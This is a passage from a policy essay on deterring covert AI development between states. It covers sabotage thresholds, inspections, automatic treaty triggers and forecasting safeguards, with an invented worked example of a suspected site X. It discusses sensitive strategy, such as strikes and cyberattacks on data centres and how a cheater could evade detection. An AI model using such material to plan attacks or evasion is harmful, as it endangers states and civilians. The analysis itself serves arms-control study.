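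Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest conflicts to deter, because the losses they would bring are obvious. Small, deniable attacks are harder to deter because an attacker with almost nothing to lose has little reason not to try, even when the attack will probably fail. The threshold formula can justify an inexpensive, low-risk response at a very low probability. Governments that used low thresholds for cyberattacks and high ones for missiles could therefore act sensibly in each case and still sabotage each other often enough to start a crisis.

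A threat of sabotage can also increase fear before any government adopts it as policy. An August 2026 CNAS report considered how the United States might stop China from developing AGI first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the report's author, Jacob Stokes, as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that missiles and bombs would be the most dangerous option. Stokes also sensibly said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

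The reaction in China was hostile. *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, an editorial in the state newspaper Global Times, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism. It stressed the think tank's close ties to official Washington and suggested that some of the think tank's ideas could become policy. A Chinese planner who believed this would have a reason to disperse data centres and keep quiet about them, and American analysts might then find the silence suspicious.

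### When an innocent suspect would open its doors

An innocent state can reduce the chance of a mistaken strike by letting inspectors in, but it will lose some secrets. Suppose again that the state would lose 100 units in a strike, and that an inspection would reveal secrets worth 8 units and lower the chance of a strike to 1 per cent. If the chance without an inspection is 5 per cent, inspection reduces the expected loss from a strike by 4 units, which is less than the secrets are worth, so the state refuses. If the chance is 20 per cent, the reduction is 19 units and inspection is clearly worthwhile. A credible threat can therefore produce transparency, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as a natural route to cooperation.

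This works only if a clean inspection is convincing. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips had been used for last month, their visit might lower the chance of a strike only from 20 to 15 per cent. That would save 5 units, so the state would again prefer secrecy. It would also refuse if it thought the accuser meant to attack anyway, because the inspection would give the accuser a map of the site. Mueller notes that transparency may calm a rival's suspicions but tends to make the rival better able to attack. A state hiding a real project has even less to gain from inspectors, unless refusing them would bring a strike sooner.

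As more innocent owners accept inspections, those who refuse look more likely to be guilty. Suppose that 10 out of 100 suspected sites conceal forbidden projects. If 60 of the 90 innocent owners accept inspections and the guilty ones refuse, the probability of guilt at each uninspected site rises from 10 to 25 per cent. If 80 accept, it rises to 50 per cent. This puts pressure on the guilty, but also on an honest company with unusually valuable secrets or a government that does military work in the same building. An accuser should therefore offer a form of inspection that such owners could accept before it counts their refusal against them.

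Proving a state's intentions is harder still. Everybody knows the United States has several advanced AI projects, so it would have to convince China that it would not use superintelligence to threaten China's survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that the United States might gain enormously from breaking such a promise once it was far stronger than everyone else, and that a later president might not share the intentions of the one who made it. American voters also might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

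But China wouldn't need complete reassurance. Suppose its leaders see a 50 per cent chance that AI can give one country overwhelming power, a 40 per cent chance that the United States would get there first, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then threaten China's survival. The chance of all three is 10 per cent. If American promises halved the last figure, the combined chance would fall to 5 per cent, which might be below the level at which China would attack.

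Promises are more believable when they are hard to break. Delaney suggests that the United States could give its AI models rules that forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block attempts to build a model without that safeguard. Inspectors would still need a way to check which rules a model actually followed.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Delaney breaks the prediction that MAIM will restrain the United States into three claims and gives a personal estimate for each.

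| Claim | Probability, if the earlier claims are true |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% |
| The United States will back down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three figures gives about 25 per cent. They are only one researcher's judgement, but they make it easier to see what evidence would change the answer.

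Arnold's objection is the easiest to test. An American intelligence team could try to judge the progress of several American laboratories, mixed in with some ordinary cloud centres, using only the kinds of information a foreign service could obtain. The government could then compare the team's report with the truth, and repeat the test after asking the laboratories to hide their work. If the team recognised nearly every case of automated AI research and rarely mistook a cloud centre for one, Arnold would be largely wrong. If it often confused the two, no government could safely use MAIM's red line, however well it understood the theory.

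Companies could provide evidence by measuring how much their research speeds up as they automate more of it. If each gain still took months, a rival would have time to investigate before attacking. A jump within a few days would support MIRI's position and also make waiting more dangerous. Engineers could test the value of sabotage by attacking a training run on their own cluster and timing the recovery. A year's delay might deter a state that hoped to dominate the world, but a week's would hardly do so.

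Leaders' beliefs are harder to measure. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts don't think China is about to fall decisively behind, which would explain why it is not threatening American data centres now. The lack of known sabotage is weak evidence of what leaders believe, because a successful operation might look like an accident. Government spending would be better evidence, such as money for moving data centres underground or training special units to attack a rival's. If both governments came to fear losing control of AI more than losing the race, the threat of sabotage might matter less. Root (2026) uses game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* to argue that such shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

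Some of the disagreement would remain after all these tests. Delaney points out that people differ on how bad a nuclear war would be, on whether anyone can make superintelligence safe without a long pause, and on how they would feel about a future shared with China. Someone who is nearly certain that an unrestrained race will end in human extinction may want to keep the threat of sabotage even if a third of the strikes would hit innocent sites. A person who expects superintelligence to arrive slowly and nuclear deterrence to survive it could conclude from the same error rates that no such strike is worth the risk.

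## Writing the thresholds down and keeping to them

If ministers disagree about how dangerous AI is, they are unlikely to settle the matter in the week after analysts report a suspicious site. By then some will already want a particular response, and they can pick an action threshold that justifies it. If a government sets its thresholds earlier, ministers have to argue about them before anyone knows which response the thresholds will support.

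AI companies already make promises of this kind about their own models. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls them if-then commitments. If a model gains a specified dangerous ability, the company must have specified protections in place, and will delay the model if necessary. A government could similarly commit to a specified step once the probability of a violation passes a set figure.

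### What the document has to settle

The first entry defines the violation. Panda and McKeon call definitions "really annoying (and critical)", and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows why. It counts FLOP either in the number format the operator used or as the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever total is higher. Any further training of a model that predates the treaty has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, which site X could pass in 42 minutes.

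The draft also says that unauthorised AI development above its training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so the accuser wouldn't have to prove what the owners wanted. Even a secret repeat of DeepSeek-R1's training would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, which is the ground for using force.

Next, officials list the possible responses, estimate the cost of each and use the threshold formula to work out its probability band. They also name who decides and set a review date.

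Each response also needs a minimum level of analytic confidence. This stops ministers from taking a harsh step when better evidence is within easy reach, though it doesn't help when a government has to choose at once. If the probability is high enough for sanctions but the confidence is too low, ministers should take the next milder step and give the analysts a deadline for finding better evidence. After the deadline, ministers should choose between reversible measures on probability alone. Otherwise a rival could avoid sanctions for ever by keeping the evidence poor.

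### A filled-in page for site X

This page is an invented example in which, as before, the rival has agreed not to carry out large training runs. It uses the original figures, in which an unanswered violation does 1,000 units of harm, and adds two mild steps. A private question prevents 20 units of harm if the violation is real and does 0.1 units of harm either way, so it is worth asking when the probability of a violation is above 0.5 per cent. A two-month export freeze does 10 units of harm and prevents 200 units of harm from delay if the violation is real, so it is worth adding above 5 per cent.

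| Entry | Site X (invented) |
|---|---|
| Violation | A training run above 10²⁴ FLOP since the agreement began. An undeclared data centre is not a violation in itself |
| Who estimates the probability | Two teams of analysts who have not seen the cost figures |
| Low confidence | One believable source on what the chips are doing |
| Moderate confidence | Two such sources with separate origins, and both teams above the threshold |
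| High confidence | Also direct evidence such as verified training logs, and no quick check left that could change the decision |
| Review | Every June and after every inspection. Changes apply only to cases opened later |

| Response | Lowest probability | Minimum confidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private question | 0.5% | None | Foreign minister |
| Request for an inspection | 2% | Low | Foreign minister |
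| Two-month export freeze, added to the request | 5% | Low | Trade minister |
| Sanctions | 30% | Moderate | Cabinet |
| Strike | 90%, and less than a 0.18% chance of a major war | High | Head of government, with the legislature's consent |

The thresholds on the page for inspections and sanctions are the calculated ones, rounded. The threshold for a strike is 90 per cent, which comes from giving double weight to harm the government itself causes. At 90 per cent, a strike is worth 180 units more than sanctions if there is no risk of war. A 0.18 per cent chance of a war causing 100,000 units of harm would cancel that advantage. Ministers could hardly ever be that sure a nuclear-armed rival would not retaliate, so the page nearly rules out a strike.

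The analysts' estimate of 17 per cent, with one human source on what the chips are doing, leads to an inspection request and an export freeze. If they had wrongly counted the images and the power records as independent, they would have reported 38 per cent. That is high enough for sanctions, but their confidence would still have been low, so the government's first response would have been the same, and they would then have had two months to find their mistake.

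### Numbers or words

In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that a plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba had a "fair" chance of success. The officers who assessed it had meant about 30 per cent, but the word sounded more encouraging. The landing, at the Bay of Pigs, was a disaster. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes an account in which one of those officers, General David Gray, still regretted in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures.

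The same article used 888,328 forecasts of world events to test how much accuracy is lost when probabilities are put into words. Rounding the numerical forecasts to match common verbal categories consistently made them less accurate, even when the categories were the official terms that intelligence agencies recommend. However, those events had clear outcomes, and analysts may never learn the truth about a secret data centre.

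Stating probabilities in words also lets people avoid being wrong. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), "might happen" can mean anything from 10 to 90 per cent. An official scale that gives each word a range helps less than one would expect, because people often interpret a word as a probability outside its range even with the scale in front of them. Their interpretation can also depend on how bad the event would be. A minister who fears AI may therefore read "possible" as a higher probability than a colleague does, and then count the same fear again when judging how much harm a violation would do.

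Many analysts nevertheless dislike numbers. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) reports that Canadian analysts found them hard to calculate when basic facts were unknown and worried that they would mislead. Survey experiments by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) partly support these concerns, since weak estimators became more overconfident when they put numbers on their judgements. A threshold of 27.5 per cent for site X would also look far more exact than the guesses about costs used to set it. Officials can reduce this problem by rounding and showing the range of estimates.

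Governments may be able to agree only on vague words in a treaty. The 1996 test-ban treaty says its monitoring system must be able to meet the treaty's verification requirements but never quantifies them, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV* points out. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls many of its own numbers guesses and would leave most details to annexes.

The treaty text could say "credible" and leave the probability to an annex or each government's own rules. The drawback is that one government could read "credible" as 5 per cent and another as 60, and neither would know until a crisis. They could at least exchange their figures privately. Karnofsky advises companies to start with rough thresholds and refine them, since thorough research could take years. That seems right for governments too, provided they refine the thresholds between crises.

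### What to publish

A government's thresholds can deter rivals and help innocent governments avoid suspicious behaviour only if those governments know the thresholds. One objection is that cheaters also learn how much they can get away with.

How much a cheater learns depends on which numbers the government publishes. The owners of site X can't work out how close they are to sanctions just from reading that sanctions begin at 30 per cent, because they don't know what the analysts have seen. But if they read that satellite searches tend to miss sites below 10 megawatts, they know to build below that size. A government can therefore publish its definition of a violation, its responses and most of its action thresholds, and keep secret its alarm levels and how it weighs each kind of evidence.

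A government can also publish the penalties. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to set down which rights and privileges a violator risks losing. A company or ministry planning a covert AI project would then know what it risked, and governments would have less to argue about after discovering one.

Publishing a threshold for force is riskier. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in 2013, he did not strike and instead accepted a deal under which Syria gave up its declared stockpile. The deal removed far more of the weapons than a limited strike could have destroyed, yet critics said that American threats had lost their credibility. A government can avoid this problem by publishing only a minimum, such as a promise never to strike a data centre when it is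 less than 90 per cent certain of secret AI development, which reassures an innocent rival without committing the government to attack.

### Automatic triggers

A threshold has no effect if nobody is willing to invoke it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. No member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have instead asked for improvised missions in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere.

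The voting rule is unlikely to be the reason. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. But a government has to make the accusation, because the OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation themselves, as the director-general reminded members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

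In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Uppsala University in June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a way to remove this obstacle for AI. A new international organisation would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and certain anomalies in the data would automatically trigger an inspection. They argue that states have not used challenge inspections when the violator had a great power as its patron, so a treaty should not depend on one state being willing to accuse another.

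The proposal came out of a two-day research event, and the published summary lists no cases to support the claim about patrons. Some of its data also need checking. It reports that in its set of 33 treaties, only bilateral agreements have clauses protecting satellites and other national technical means, but the multilateral test-ban treaty also has one.

Syria fits the claim well, since Russia protected it. In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) examines why a government with intelligence good enough to choose targets had not requested an inspection first. But patrons don't explain every case. In the convention's first years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba accused the United States, yet neither accuser requested an inspection.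 Accusers may also fear that they will expose their sources, or that inspectors will find nothing and appear to clear a guilty state.

Existing and proposed rules place the political decision at different points:

| Rule | What starts the process | What decides whether inspectors go |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A member's request | They go unless three-quarters of the council object within 12 hours |
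| Test-ban treaty, not yet in force | A member's request | 30 of 51 council members must approve within 96 hours |
| MIRI draft on the book's website | A member's request or the agency's own analysis | 8 of 15 council members must approve |
| Scher and colleagues | A member's request or analysis by the treaty's technical body | The United States and China must both agree |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | An anomaly in the monitoring data | No accusation needed |

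The majority vote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* solves part of the problem, because a powerful country can't use a veto to protect a friend and no government has to accuse another by name. But eight governments still have to vote against a powerful country's friend. The council also needs ten members present, so the powerful country could block the vote by persuading five others to stay away with it.

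In the earlier example, a government screens 500 sites for one covert AI project. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, automatically inspecting every alarm loses about 25 units in wasted visits and gains about 215 from the real project. A council that rejected four of the five false alarms would save 20 units, but if it also blocked the real case more than about 9 per cent of the time, it would do worse than the automatic rule.

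The same figures show why only inspections should be automatic. Only 13 per cent of those alarms are right, far below the threshold for sanctions. A rival could also exploit a trigger it understood. The MIRI draft allows 20 inspections a year in each country, so a rival could use them up by setting off 20 harmless alarms in January and start its covert project in February. Much of the data would come from the country under suspicion, so missing data would have to count as an anomaly too.

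A combination looks better than either extreme. An anomaly could start the inspection, and the council could stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, as in the chemical weapons treaty. Longer or more intrusive visits could need separate approval. Under the test-ban treaty, for example, an inspection continues after the first progress report unless a majority objects, but drilling for radioactive samples requires a majority in favour. Governments without any treaty could still require their ministers to meet within two days of an alarm and record a decision.

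Even if a trigger automatically sends inspectors to a site, they could lose days at the border if practical arrangements are not in place. In May 2025, 51 members of the chemical weapons treaty had not told the OPCW where its inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies the inspectors could use.

### Safeguards against pressure and bias

Political pressure can affect an estimate without anyone giving an order, because analysts usually know what their ministers want and may worry about their careers. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, noted that Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, had begun cutting her office's staff and had revoked the security clearances of some current and former officers. Whatever the reasons for such measures, analysts who fear losing their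 clearance may be more reluctant to disagree.

The best-supported safeguard is to score past forecasts. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If inspectors find no violation at site X, an analyst who said 17 per cent scores 0.03 and one who said 38 per cent scores 0.14. If they find a violation, the scores are 0.69 and 0.38. One case is little evidence of an analyst's reliability, but scores over hundreds of forecasts show which analysts are reliable.

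*Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) reports that tournaments can improve accuracy and that some forecasters are consistently better than others. Scoring forecasts requires exact questions with deadlines. *Forecasting Tournaments* observes that without them, forecasters who were wrong can say that the event almost happened or will happen eventually.

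Few suspicions about secret sites are clearly confirmed or ruled out, so agencies would have to score analysts on related questions, such as whether a site will add a substation by March. Skill at answering these questions may not fully carry over to judging whether a site is secretly training AI. Agencies should also inspect a few sites that analysts consider harmless, because inspecting only suspicious sites would miss the projects that analysts wrongly dismissed.

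Independent second teams have a mixed record. Combining separate estimates tends to improve accuracy, and Tetlock and colleagues recommend combining them and giving more weight to the better forecasters. But a team chosen for its opinions can make estimates less accurate. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, mostly known for hard-line views, reassess Soviet military power. The panel found no evidence of a Soviet system for tracking submarines by means other than sound, yet suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one. Many of its other estimates proved too high.

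A second team should therefore see the raw evidence before it sees the first team's conclusion, and someone who does not favor a particular response should choose its members. The second team may be most useful for catching errors such as the double counting at site X, which averaging the two teams' estimates would hide.

Recorded dissent preserves information, but the evidence that it changes decisions is weaker. The State Department's dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme did not prevent the war. A dissent is useful when the dissenter names the disputed evidence and estimates how much the probability would change without it. Under that rule, the Department of Energy, which rejected the argument about the aluminium tubes but accepted the conclusion, would have had to say how strong the case was without them.

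There are good reasons to keep estimates of probability separate from judgements of harm, but there have been few direct tests of this in government. Analysts would report a probability without recommending a response, and ministers would decide how serious the possible harms were before seeing that number. Research on how people interpret words such as "likely" gives some indirect support, because it shows that the severity of an outcome can affect judgements of its probability. The separation can't be complete, since analysts read the newspapers and can guess which estimates would lead to a crisis.

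### Signs that the process is failing

If estimates keep moving towards the policy ministers already prefer, the analysis may be biased. Analysts who have used their evidence properly should expect their next revision to average out to no change, because their current estimate already reflects any change they can foresee. For example, the inspection considered earlier would either raise the estimate for site X from 17 to 76 per cent or lower it to 4, and the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is still 17. A real project can also produce a steady rise, so a run of increases does not prove bias, but each increase should come with new, dated evidence.

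Ministers may also change a threshold during a crisis, sometimes for a good reason, such as learning that a new algorithm makes small clusters dangerous. MIRI's draft lets the head of its agency change the compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A government could apply the same rule to action thresholds for mild responses. For a strike, it would be safer to let ministers only raise the threshold, because ministers who lower it during a crisis have probably already decided to attack.

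Routine dismissal of alarms is harder to interpret. If only 3.5 per cent of alarms are right, analysts should dismiss nearly all of them, so a high dismissal rate does not show that anything is wrong. The danger is that analysts start dismissing alarms without examining them. Managers can test for this by secretly adding invented cases that resemble a real covert AI project to the queue and counting how many the analysts escalate. They would have to withdraw each test case before it reached a minister.

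Several reports may come from one source, so a larger file doesn't necessarily contain more evidence. Ministers should therefore see the number of separate sources next to the number of reports. If the number of reports keeps rising but the number of sources doesn't, the estimated probability of secret AI development should hardly change.
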